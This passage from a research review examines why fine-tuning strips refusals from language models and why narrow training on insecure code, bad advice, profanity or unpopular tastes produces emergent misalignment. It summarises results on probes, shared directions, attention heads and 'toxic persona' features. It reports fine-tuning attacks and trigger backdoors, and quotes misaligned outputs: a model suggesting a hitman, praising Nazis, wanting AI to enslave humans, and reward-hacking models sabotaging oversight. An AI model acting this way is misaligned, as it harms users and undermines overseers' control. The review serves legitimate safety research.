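The general set must therefore have had a stronger effect on the model in some other way. The sets differed in the style of their answers and probably in how strongly the model initially tended to refuse the requests. Tian and colleagues matched the number of examples, but that doesn't equalize how strongly each set affects the model.

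Tian and colleagues also trained probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in three models, before and after fine-tuning on harmful data. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC stayed above 0.97 in the later layers, even though the fine-tuned models complied with at least 97% of the harmful requests on one benchmark. The fine-tuned models therefore still contained the information needed to separate the two kinds of request, though possibly in a different form, because the probes were trained anew for each model.

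### Harmless training weakens refusal too

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, tested whether ordinary training also weakens refusals, using 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models. If only harmful training weakened them, the spread of lost refusals would at least suggest a link to harm. Three of the five ordinary data sets consist of varied instructions with helpful answers, one of them about programming. The other two contain school mathematics problems and medical exam questions.

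In 84 of the 138 versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. Nearly all of the weakening came from the instruction data. Training on Alpaca, a widely used set of general instructions, weakened refusals in all 21 main runs that used it, with a median rise in compliance of 22 points. Training on the mathematics problems weakened refusals in only one of the main models, and training on the medical questions in none. Llama 3.1 originally refused a request about robbing a bank, and the version trained on mathematics still refused, but the version trained on Alpaca answered it.

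These data sets contain no statements approving of robbery, so weaker refusals in a category absent from the training data are not evidence that training changed the model's moral judgments.

Cao and colleagues also looked for the point inside the model where the change occurs. They trained harmfulness probes on each original model and applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. At the last token of the request, the AUC was at least 0.9987 in every version, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. Because almost every AUC was close to 1, they also measured how far apart the two groups of requests were:

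d′ = (mean harmful score − mean harmless score) / spread within the groups

Dividing the new d′ by the original gives the share of the separation that remained after fine-tuning. The decision token is again the last formatting token before the answer.

| What the probe reads | Where | Refusal weakened | Refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | End of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Harmfulness | Decision token | 0.38 | 0.87 |
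| Length of the request | End of the request | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Length of the request | Decision token | 0.58 | 0.72 |

The models still distinguished harmful requests at the end of the request, but much less of the distinction reached the decision token. The median fell to 0.38 because the typical gap between the groups shrank to 0.53 of its original size and the spread within them grew by a factor of 1.30. Dividing 0.53 by 1.30 gives about 0.41, close to the measured 0.38.

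The length probe shows that fine-tuning disturbs the decision token in general, but the harmfulness reading follows refusal more closely. Across the 138 versions, the more compliance rose, the less separation remained at the decision token (rank correlation −0.87). Individual requests showed the same pattern. On a scale where 0 is the average harmless request and 1 is the original average for harmful ones, requests that a model went on to answer had a median of 0.39 at the decision token, versus 0.62 for those it still refused. At the end of the request, the answered ones were still at 0.95.

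The near-perfect AUC partly reflects differences between the collections the harmful and harmless requests came from. On requests from other collections, where refusal had weakened, 84% of the separation remained at the end of the request, compared with 46% at the decision token. The two positions still differ, but it is less certain that the reading at the end of the request is unaffected. Probes also can't show whether the change at the decision token caused the extra compliance.

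These results differ from those of Ball and colleagues, who found that jailbreak prompts often reduce the harmfulness reading at the end of the instruction itself. A jailbreak prompt may change how the model interprets a request, while fine-tuning mostly changes how it responds. If so, a shared moral judgment could matter for persuasion in a conversation even if it contributes little to the spread of lost refusals after fine-tuning.

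### Which harmless data carries over

In *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), Wang, Hu and colleagues argue that the important property of training data is whether it teaches the model to answer questions it would otherwise have refused. Harmful data does this, and so do harmless questions that the model wrongly hesitates to answer.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on several data sets and scored its answers to harmful requests from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit help). The model scored 1.13 after training on ordinary harmless data, 2.82 after training on harmless data it had initially tended to refuse, and 4.64 after training on openly harmful data. The order was the same in two other models. Another test used the same harmless answers throughout, and stronger initial resistance to the training requests led to more harmful answers after training.

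Training a model to answer requests it had refused did not always weaken its other refusals. The original model refused requests in two harmless data sets at nearly the same rate, 91% and 94%. After training on the first set, it answered 69% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase, but after training on the second, it answered only 5%. The requests in the second set shared a predictable surface feature, so the model could learn a narrow exception for them and keep its other refusals. Wang and colleagues ran each condition only once, but the difference is large. It supports the possibility, raised in *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, that a model can learn to comply as a shallow habit.

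The study may also explain the puzzle in the coding experiment. Llama initially refused 98% of the requests in the general harmful set, which Tian and colleagues also used. If their Qwen model initially refused a smaller share of the requests in the code sets, it would have learned less about abandoning refusals from training on them.

Cao and colleagues found that training Llama on Alpaca, a harmless dataset of ordinary instructions, substantially raised its compliance with harmful requests, while Wang and colleagues found almost no change with a cleaned version of the same data. The cleaning or the training settings could explain the difference, but neither study tested which.

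### Refusals for lack of ability

Chatbots also decline requests because they can't fulfil them, as when a user asks for an action that needs a tool the chatbot lacks, or for facts about something that doesn't exist. These refusals involve no moral judgment, which makes them a useful control. Kabir and Tiganj measured how often their models accepted questions about non-existent things and made up an answer:

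| Model | Original | Trained to comply with harmful requests | Refusal direction removed | Trained to comply, then to admit its limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 61% | 99% | 76% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 97% | 13% | 2% |

Training on harmful requests almost eliminated these refusals as well. Some of the trained models claimed to have carried out actions they had no means of performing. If the training had shifted the models only along a moral direction, these refusals would have remained, so the models must have learned something broader, such as a habit of accepting every request.

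The last column shows that one kind of refusal can also improve with little change in the other. After a little training in admitting its limits, Llama almost stopped inventing answers, but its compliance with harmful requests fell only from 81% to 76%. Qwen's compliance stayed at about 74%.

Removing the refusal direction separated them in the opposite way, raising Llama's harmful compliance from 23% to 78% without making it invent more answers. Llama's refusals for lack of ability don't seem to depend on the direction that its safety refusals use. Compliance training affected both kinds of refusal, so a shared refusal direction can't fully explain the spread either.

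### What a decisive experiment would need

A better experiment would train separate copies of a model to comply in single categories, such as insults, fraud and cruelty to animals, and test every copy on all of them. It would also test refusals based on copyright, on an arbitrary ban such as a forbidden word, and on lack of ability. The possible explanations predict different results for a copy trained only on fraud:

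| Explanation | Refusals about other moral harms | Refusals about arbitrary bans | Refusals for lack of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate safeguards | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Shared moral direction | Weaker | Little changed | Unchanged |
| Shared refusal mechanism | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker only if they use the same mechanism |
| General habit of accepting requests | Weaker | Weaker | Weaker |

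The training has to affect each copy equally, because equal numbers of examples can change a model by very different amounts. One way is to stop training each copy when its refusal rate in the category it is trained on has fallen to a fixed level, say from 95% to 50%. This would also keep refusal rates in the other categories from getting close to zero, where differences between them disappear.

When lost refusals spread to another kind of harm, the change can look small in percentages, because a model's refusal rate p changes slowly near 100%. The log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), correct for this. Suppose that training on insults lowers refusals of insults from 95% to 50% and refusals of fraud from 99% to 95%. The fall is 45 percentage points for insults and only 4 for fraud. In log-odds, insults fall from 2.94 to 0 and fraud falls from 4.60 to 2.94. The change for fraud is 1.65, more than half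 as large as the change for insults.

Each copy also needs a counterpart trained on harmless requests that have the same style and that the original model resisted equally. Comparing the two would show the effect of the harmful content. Each condition needs several runs, because Cao and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could alter harmful compliance by up to 26 points.

The results would support a shared moral direction if training on fraud weakened refusals about cruelty more than refusals to use a forbidden word, and more than training on the harmless counterpart weakened either. The experiment should also run in reverse, because if training a model to use the forbidden word weakened its refusals about fraud just as much, the spread would need no moral explanation.

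## How far bad behaviour spreads after narrow training

In emergent misalignment, a model gives harmful answers to people who asked for nothing harmful. This differs from losing refusals, because a chatbot without refusals may still do only what its users ask. Emergent misalignment is relevant to the hypothesis because, if one notion of good and bad guides everything a model does, training it to do one bad thing should make it behave worse in general.

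### Insecure code and eight questions

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, which the team first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw, without a comment or warning. The data never mentioned security. GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code before this training, but did so more than 80% of the time afterwards.

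The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. When a user said they had had enough of their husband, the model suggested hiring a hitman. Other answers praised Nazi ideology or said that AI should enslave humans. An unmodified GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values, and a similar judge scored coherence. According to the supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, answers that scored below 50 for coherence were excluded, and the rest counted as misaligned if they scored below 30 for alignment.

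By this measure, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original's. After the same training, about 50% of the newer GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned, but very few of GPT-3.5's and almost none of the small GPT-4o-mini's. Betley and colleagues suggest that a model has to infer the malicious intention behind the code before it can apply that intention to other subjects, and that weaker models may be unable to infer it.

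These percentages are averages over only eight questions. A score of 20% could mean that a model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on every question, or 80% of the time on two questions and never on the other six. As thezvi pointed out, even the question about ruling the world got misaligned answers only about half the time. The fine-tuned models also did worse on two much larger benchmarks, which cover ethical violations in social situations and common falsehoods, so the effect isn't limited to the eight questions.

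### The same code for a good reason

Training GPT-4o on secure code did not make it broadly misaligned, so fine-tuning on code is not enough to cause the effect. In a more informative control, the training data had the same insecure code, but the user explicitly asked for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Those models did not become broadly misaligned either.

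The two data sets contain the same code, so the code cannot explain the difference. Betley and colleagues conclude that the assistant's apparent intent matters. A referee disagreed in the peer review file of *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, arguing that the mention of a class might be a strong harmless cue that overrides the rest of the training, without any inference about motives.

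In reply, Betley and colleagues cited a later finding that subtle errors in advice cause slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. This is evidence that the models don't just react to crude signs of badness, but it doesn't address the point about harmless cues. A better test would keep the cue but make the conduct bad. For example, a teacher could ask for secure code to show a class and receive code with a hidden flaw.

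The control fits the hypothesis, since writing flawed code for a lesson is not bad behaviour. It fits a change of persona equally well, because a teacher's assistant and a saboteur are different characters even when they write the same program.

### Malice with the refusals intact

Betley and colleagues also replicated a published fine-tuning attack that makes a model comply with harmful requests. The resulting jailbroken models complied but did not show the broad misalignment of the insecure-code models, which typically still refused explicitly harmful requests.

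The referee considered emergent misalignment unsurprising because Arditi and colleagues had already found a single direction behind most refusals, and narrow training could disable it. The differences between models that only lost their refusals and models that became misaligned are strong evidence against this explanation. Losing refusals doesn't explain why a model would recommend a hitman to someone who asked for marriage advice, and the models that did so still mostly refused harmful requests.

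The surviving refusals are also a problem for the hypothesis, because they should have weakened if the training had pushed the model far towards "bad" along a direction that refusal depends on. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice. The model's answers to innocent questions became misaligned, but the training had no strong effect on its results on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests.

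A defender of the hypothesis could argue that these requests were too blatant to test it, since a moderate shift toward bad behaviour should weaken borderline refusals first. But if the model still refused borderline requests too, how harmful its advice is and how willing it is to grant harmful requests would have to depend on largely different things.

### When compliance training does bring malice

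The jailbroken control suggests that compliance and malice are separable, but *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* found that they often occur together. It studied "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply with every request, for example to measure how dangerous a model's abilities are. On the eight questions, Jinx, a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B, often suggested dangerous or criminal acts and expressed a wish for world domination. A helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often, and most of those were wishes for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better.

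Little is public about how developers trained these models, so the researchers trained their own from Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. They first used examples of compliance with harmful requests, then reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, with mathematics problems mixed in to preserve general abilities. Both the Claude and the Qwen models became somewhat misaligned, generally more so as training continued. When they replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless data, compliance with harmful requests stayed low and no egregious misalignment appeared.

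The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

- **Training.** Betley and colleagues replicated an existing attack on GPT-4o, and such attacks can work with only a few harmful examples. The helpful-only study used other models and two stages of training aimed at full compliance. If misalignment builds up gradually, a model could lose its refusals well before it starts to volunteer harm.
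- **The answers in the data.** The helpful-only researchers also trained one Qwen model on answers to the same harmful requests from three different models, and the amount of misalignment varied with the source.
- **What counts as misaligned.** A wish for fewer safety filters is a natural extension of learning never to refuse. It is worrying in a powerful model, but it is much milder than advice to commit murder.

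In the comments on the study, a reader who had run similar experiments informally reported two results, without figures. Answers that gave plain instructions in a neutral style caused much less misalignment than explicitly obedient or enthusiastic ones. Adding requests about torture and genocide to a data set about weapons, drugs and sabotage caused no further misalignment. If the training worked by pushing the model along a moral direction, the worse requests should have pushed it further, unless the milder ones had already pushed it as far as it would go. The effect of style suggests that the model also learns what kind of character would give such an answer.

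The strongest evidence that a model can comply with harmful requests without being broadly misaligned comes from a remedy in the same study. The researchers wrote a "constitution" describing a well-behaved assistant that complies with all requests, and added training on conversations about it and, in some versions, on documents based on it. The resulting models still complied with harmful requests but were much less misaligned on other questions. To check whether the training had only hidden the misalignment, the researchers had the models answer harmful requests before asking them about seeking power. Misalignment rose slightly in the models trained on documents but stayed well below that of the other helpful-only models.

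Jinx and the helpful-only Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not have this extra training, often expressed regret when a user asked about a harmful answer they had given, and called the answer inappropriate. Kabir and Tiganj's models likewise complied with requests that they still rated as serious violations. Compliance training seems to leave much of a model's moral judgment in place, even when it causes some misalignment.

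### Bad advice

Insecure code is an unusual thing to train a chatbot on, and the referee asked whether the effect was a quirk of programming. Later studies found it after training on harmful advice in ordinary language. In their replies in the peer review file of *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley and colleagues list the following rates of misaligned answers from a study by Chua and colleagues:

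| Training data | Qwen3-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 18% | 48% |
| Bad legal advice | 5% | 40% |
| Bad security advice | 14% | 51% |
| Insecure code | not listed | 48% |

The subject of the training data makes little difference in GPT-4.1, but in Qwen, bad medical advice causes more than three times as much misalignment as bad legal advice. Turner and colleagues reported misalignment rates close to 40% in a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, so smaller open models can also become strongly misaligned with suitable data.

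Narrow training can also cause misalignment even if only some of the examples are harmful. OpenAI researchers mixed good and bad examples and found that bad medical advice caused misalignment once it made up 25% of the data, while insecure code had to make up 75%. This may be because anyone can recognise dangerous medical advice as harmful, while a flaw in a program could be a mistake.

OpenAI found that training a model to give wrong answers in any one of many narrow domains, including mathematics, caused emergent misalignment, while training it to give correct answers did not. The wrong answers don't have to be dangerous to have this effect. A wrong answer to a mathematics problem harms no one directly, although an assistant that gives one on purpose is being dishonest. The result therefore fits a general distinction between good and bad answers at least as well as a specifically moral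 one.

Some bad behaviour spreads less. Models that learned through reinforcement learning to cheat on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. Deception and sabotage are more like cheating than praising dictators is, so the cheating may have spread only to similar behaviours.

### Swearing and unpopular taste

Several informal experiments have fine-tuned models on vulgar or ugly but harmless text, which helps test whether the shared direction is purely moral. All found some misalignment.

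*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 2,000 answers containing swear words. A chatbot first wrote answers about topics from Wikipedia, and a second model added the swearing while keeping the facts. Two models were then used to filter out any rewritten answers that had become objectionable in other ways.

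The automatic judge rated many of the answers as misaligned, but it tended to mark down swearing even after the author told it to consider only the content. The author therefore read the 75 worst-rated answers and found 10 that were clearly malicious and 2 that were merely selfish. The rate of clearly malicious answers overall must be lower than 10 in 75, because these 75 had the worst ratings. A model trained on the original, polite answers gave no malicious ones.

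The behaviour was also different in kind. In one answer, the model wished for a body so it could experience what it had read about. It often proposed left-wing policies, such as a global minimum wage, when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. The author thought that even the harmful answers sounded like those of an unpleasant person who swears a lot, whereas models trained on insecure code sound "cartoonishly evil". A follow-up, *megasilverfist's shortform*, reported that the misalignment directions of models trained on different data form distinct clusters, though nearly all of that evidence comes from one training run per data set.

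Taste has less to do with morality than swearing does. Woodruff, in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, noticed that misaligned models tended to prefer unpopular music, art and atmospheres, and tested whether training a model on unpopular preferences would make it misaligned. The training data consisted of open questions about taste, with answers that stated an unpopular preference. These answers harm nobody and don't go against anything the user asked for. After this training, 15.9% of GPT-4.1's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. Training on popular preferences stated just as forcefully, as a control, caused notably less misalignment. Mild and carefully explained versions of the unpopular preferences still caused misalignment, and Woodruff repeated the main result in a Qwen model.

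At 15.9%, the rate is about a third of what insecure code causes in the same model, so harmful content seems to add something. It is still far too high to fit the purely moral version of the hypothesis, unless the preferences were associated with bad characters. That is possible because Woodruff chose some of the preferences from the tastes of misaligned models and had Claude Sonnet 4 suggest more. The model may have learned the association from its training text, if novels and films tend to give villains strange tastes.

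A reader of Woodruff's post asked whether the model had become evil or only learned to give unpopular answers, since many harmful suggestions are also unpopular. The reader proposed testing this with questions where the harmful answer and the unpopular answer differ. For example, "follow your passion" is popular but poor career advice, according to Claude. A model that had only learned to give unpopular answers would still reject it, while one that had learned to be harmful would start to recommend it.

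*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* reports emergent misalignment after training on harmless answers that mention excrement, which may be the trigger least related to morality so far. The post notes that such answers break a norm of polite conversation, but describes this as an extremely vague norm to explain the result. Together with the results on swearing and taste, this favours an explanation broader than moral valence, such as a general evaluative direction or a character who enjoys breaking norms.

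### The dispute about robustness

The referee objected, among other things, to the small number of questions. On a further set of 48 questions that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance, the rate was about 3% or less in every model except GPT-4o. Betley and colleagues replied that GPT-4.1 had since shown much higher rates on the same questions. They also varied the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, and found the effect at every temperature they tried.

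In July 2026, Rao and colleagues raised a different doubt, about how stable these changes in behaviour are. Earlier work had suggested that emergent misalignment is easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues, for example, found that a few hundred harmless examples restored a misaligned model's good behaviour. Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again, and also tried the opposite order. Both data sets used the same 6,000 questions. At regular intervals during training, the team sampled 50 answers to each of the eight standard questions.

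The first round of bad advice made the model misaligned, as expected. The good advice then seemed to work quickly, with a large drop in misalignment after just 40 examples. The second round of bad advice had little effect, as if the good advice had made the model resistant to it.

However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, the immunity disappeared and the model became misaligned again in the second bad round. They report that the rapid recovery also largely disappeared. They saw similar trends with medical advice. They found no internal sign that reliably coincided with the onset of misalignment, although an earlier study had reported a sudden change of this kind.

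Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment, and the artefact they found concerns recovery from it. Their results support a narrower conclusion than theirs, that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than its discoverers claimed. Matching the lengths of the answers made the model easier to misalign a second time, which hardly suggests that the effect isn't real. They also used only one model. Their warning about data sets applies more widely, because a researcher who compares bad data with good data may also be comparing short answers with long ones. The control in which users ask for insecure code for a class avoids this problem, because its answers are the same as those in the bad data.

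*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, which predates the challenge, takes the opposite view. It argues that the effect is robust because newer data sets cause misalignment more consistently, and with more coherent answers, than insecure code does. This evidence addresses the complaint about low rates, but not the one about recovery.

The fine-tuning method also affects how far bad behaviour spreads. Many of these studies use LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A number called the rank sets the addition's capacity. Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, tried ranks from 2 to 512 and found the most misalignment at around 50. Cundy hypothesises that limited capacity forces the model to become generally misaligned in order to write insecure code. But Rao and colleagues induced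 misalignment with rank 1, so the rank that produces the most misalignment may depend on the training data.

### When the bad behaviour appears

A misaligned model misbehaves only in some contexts, and it can do so more often when the format resembles its training data. When Betley and colleagues asked their insecure-code models to answer in the form of Python code, the rate of misaligned answers rose, even in models that had shown no misalignment before. They also trained GPT-4o on sequences of numbers generated by another copy of GPT-4o that had been instructed to be evil. The sequences often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The trained model gave the most misaligned answers when the question had the same format as the training examples. Training on sequences from a copy without those instructions had almost no effect.

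Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the request. Its answers to other questions were then misaligned only when the trigger was present. The model must have learned when to behave badly, because if training had simply reversed its notion of good and bad, the change would have shown without the trigger too.

The label on the model's part of the conversation can have a similar effect. A talk on *Emergent Misalignment*, the original study by Betley, Tan and colleagues, included results for base models trained on insecure code. The rate of misalignment was 58% when the format presented the model as an assistant, but only 6% when it presented the model as a second user. After training on secure code, the rates were 3% and 2%.

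Bad behaviour spreads across subjects in many models and after many kinds of training, but how far depends on the model, the data and the form of the question. Several mechanisms could produce this pattern. A shared evaluative direction would explain why training on flawed code or bad medical advice leads to similar answers. A persona would also explain this, as well as why one model gives profane answers and another gives murderous ones. Similarity to the training data would explain why a request for Python brings out the misalignment, but it less easily explains the bad advice about a husband.

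## Three explanations of the spread: a shared direction, a persona, similarity to the training data

If narrow training pushes a model along a shared direction, models trained on different bad data should move the same way, and a direction found in one should help repair another. *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Qwen2.5-14B.

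### A direction that misaligned models share

Researchers started with a chatbot that had been trained on bad medical advice and gave misaligned answers 18.8% of the time. At every layer, they computed the difference between its mean activations on misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this misalignment direction to the original chatbot's activations at a single middle layer made as many as 50% of its answers misaligned, although the original had never been trained on bad advice.

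The ablations used a second medical model with a much smaller LoRA adapter. Removing a single direction at every layer lowered its misalignment from 11.25% to about 1%. Removing the same direction from a model trained on reckless advice about extreme sports lowered misalignment from 20.2% to 4.5%. The directions from different data sets mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8 with each other, according to the summary in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*.

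This is the best evidence for a shared direction, but it doesn't show what the direction represents. The direction separates harmful answers from harmless ones, and a malicious character's lines would differ from an assistant's in much the same way, so it might represent a persona. To connect it to a general distinction between good and bad, a researcher would have to compare it with a direction computed from descriptions of good and bad conduct before any fine-tuning.

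Soligo and colleagues also computed separate directions from misaligned answers about gender, medicine and money. Their cosine similarities with the general direction ranged from 0.65 to 0.95. Adding the gender direction made all of the model's misaligned answers sexist. Soligo and colleagues suggest that such a direction may combine general misalignment with the topic. This is close to what the hypothesis predicts, a common part plus a remainder.

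Two vectors with a low cosine similarity can still have partly the same effect. In the smallest fine-tune studied, training adds multiples of one fixed vector to the activations, so that vector must cause the misalignment. Its cosine with the misalignment direction at the same layer was only 0.04. Yet ablating the misalignment direction from the activations at that layer reduced this model's misalignment by 76%. Adding the two vectors separately to the original model produced changes in later layers that had a cosine of 0.42 with each other, so later layers apparently turn two very different vectors into partly the same change.

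### Why training would choose the broad solution

*Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* examines why a model trained to give bad medical advice also becomes misaligned on other topics, when it could learn to give bad advice only on medicine. Ordinary training on bad medical advice produced bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice from other domains did not separate the two behaviours. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad, and with less bad data it learned neither behaviour well.

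The researchers did obtain a narrow model by adding a penalty to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = surprise at the bad medical answers + λ × change on other topics

The second term is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's word probabilities have moved from the original's, and λ sets its weight. With a large enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to general questions. A narrow solution therefore exists. They compared it with the broad one in three ways:

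- **Efficiency.** They multiplied each solution's change to the model by a range of factors and recorded the loss on the medical data at each size. The broad solution reached a lower loss with a smaller change.
- **Stability.** They replaced the learned change x with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is random noise of the same length at right angles to x. This keeps the length constant while ε sets the amount of noise. As ε grew, the loss rose faster for the narrow solution.
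- **Persistence.** They removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training. It became broadly misaligned.

The last result suggests that the narrow solution is worse even without the penalty. The narrow model's higher loss doesn't show this by itself, because a penalty usually interferes somewhat with the main task. But if the narrow solution had been equally good, nothing would have pushed the model away from it once the penalty was removed. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) looked for other narrow solutions by varying how the learning rate rises and falls during training on risky financial advice. No schedule produced clearly better general behaviour at the same or a lower training loss.

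It would be more efficient for fine-tuning to use a concept that the model already has from pretraining. Fine-tuning starts from the existing weights and makes many small adjustments, each chosen to lower the loss. If one existing direction already makes many kinds of bad answer more likely, a small change along it lowers the loss immediately. A narrow solution needs both that change and a filter to recognise medical questions.

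Even a good filter is costly because the loss for a word is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave it. Suppose a broad model always gives the bad word a probability of 0.9, for a loss of 0.105. A narrow model does the same, except that it fails to recognise 2% of the medical questions and gives the bad word a probability of 0.001 there. Its average loss is

0.98 × 0.105 + 0.02 × 6.91 ≈ 0.24

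which is more than twice as high. The paper also reports that the general direction has more influence than the narrow one on pretraining text, as one would expect of a concept the model already uses.

This argument explains why training would use a broad concept of badness if the model has one. It applies equally well to a persona, since training could also make bad answers likely by using a villainous character the model has already learned.

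### Whether the models share a circuit

Models could share a direction but compute it in different places. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless sports advice. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from a misaligned model into the original and measured how far this moved a later layer's activation towards the misalignment direction.

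Three heads were among the top five in all three models. With 368 candidates, independent random lists of five would share about 0.001 heads on average, so this can't be chance. Next, they replaced the top five heads' outputs in each misaligned model with those of the original while it wrote its answers:

| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
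|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The heads matter a lot in the financial and sports models and less in the medical one. They are also partly interchangeable between models. Moving the three shared heads' outputs from one misaligned model to another restored 59 to 119% of their original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers.

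These rates come from only nine questions, and all three models started from the same weights. Fine-tuning on any advice, harmful or not, might work through the same heads. Haseeb and Tahir also trained a model on good medical advice, and ranking its heads in the same way would test this. The heads could also be compared with those that Liga and colleagues found behind verdicts on conduct, hedges and evidence. A match would link misalignment to evaluation in general.

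### Whether shared format explains the agreement

Medical, financial and sports data all consist of a person asking for advice and an assistant giving it. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues argue that the high cosines depend on this format. They rewrote medical advice and statements of unpopular taste as short computer programs with the same content, and rewrote insecure code as advice. Training data in code format caused much less misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5%. They also compared the misalignment directions:

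| Model | Training data compared | Mean cosine across layers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Medical advice, financial advice | 0.77 |
| OLMo | Financial advice, insecure code | 0.18 |
| OLMo | Medical advice, insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, unpopular taste | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, the same kind of advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice, unpopular taste as code | −0.12 |

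The directions for bad medical advice and for a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos have a cosine of 0.80, although only the medical advice is harmful. Both data sets are conversational, and expressing the same tastes in code lowered the cosine to −0.12. Format therefore has a large effect on the measured direction, so high cosines between advice data sets are weaker evidence for a shared notion of bad than they seem.

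The low cosines don't disprove a shared notion either. Suppose misaligned answers differ from aligned ones by a vector m in a model trained on advice, and by m + 3f in a model trained on code, where f is present because that model's misaligned answers also tend to look like code. If m and f are perpendicular and have length 1, the cosine between the two directions is 1/√10, or about 0.32, even though both contain all of m.

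One ablation result is harder to reconcile with a single direction. An OLMo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction lowered this to 1.30%, but removing the misalignment direction found in a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. If the insecure-code direction were mostly shared misalignment plus some irrelevant formatting, removing it should have lowered the rate or barely changed it. The direction may contain something that was suppressing misaligned answers in the medical model. This is one case with a low starting rate, and ablating random directions would show how easily such an increase occurs.

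Models trained on data in the same format don't always share a direction. The forum writer megasilverfist, who ran the swearing experiment, compared directions from six fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The directions from two medical models trained by different people had a cosine similarity of 0.85, and those from the financial and sports models had one of 0.75. All four models were trained on advice, but the medical directions were only weakly related to the financial and sports ones. The medical directions also pointed slightly away from those of models trained on swearing and malice.

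Megasilverfist concludes that there are several independent mechanisms, but one result in the same draft fits this poorly. The directions from the swearing and malicious models had 57 to 64% of the full effect when added to the advice-trained models, compared with 12 to 15% the other way round. Independent mechanisms should hardly affect one another, but the case with a cosine of 0.04 shows how directions that are nearly unrelated can have related effects in later layers.

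### Characters among the features

Wang and colleagues offer the most developed rival explanation. They used a sparse autoencoder to find out what changes inside GPT-4o when it becomes misaligned. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a very long list:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + ...

Each d is a feature's fixed direction, and each a is a number that measures how active that feature is. Training keeps nearly all of the a's at zero for any one token, so a feature tends to represent something specific. Researchers work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

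The autoencoder had 2.1 million features, learned from GPT-4o's pretraining text. Wang and colleagues ran the original model and nine misaligned versions on 44 questions and selected the 1,000 features whose activity rose most in the misaligned versions. They then added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to test whether this caused misalignment.

The feature with the strongest effect, which the researchers named the "toxic persona", is most active on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask a chatbot to play a role. Subtracting its direction suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activity also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

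Several of the other strong features represent sarcasm, and they have different effects. The toxic persona makes GPT-4o recommend crimes without making it less accurate, while a feature for satire produces factual errors. Compared with models trained on subtly wrong advice, models trained on obviously wrong advice have a more active feature for sarcasm in fiction and give more absurd answers. Some reasoning models that OpenAI rewarded for bad answers mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning. Explaining these differences in style takes several personas rather than a single quantity of badness.

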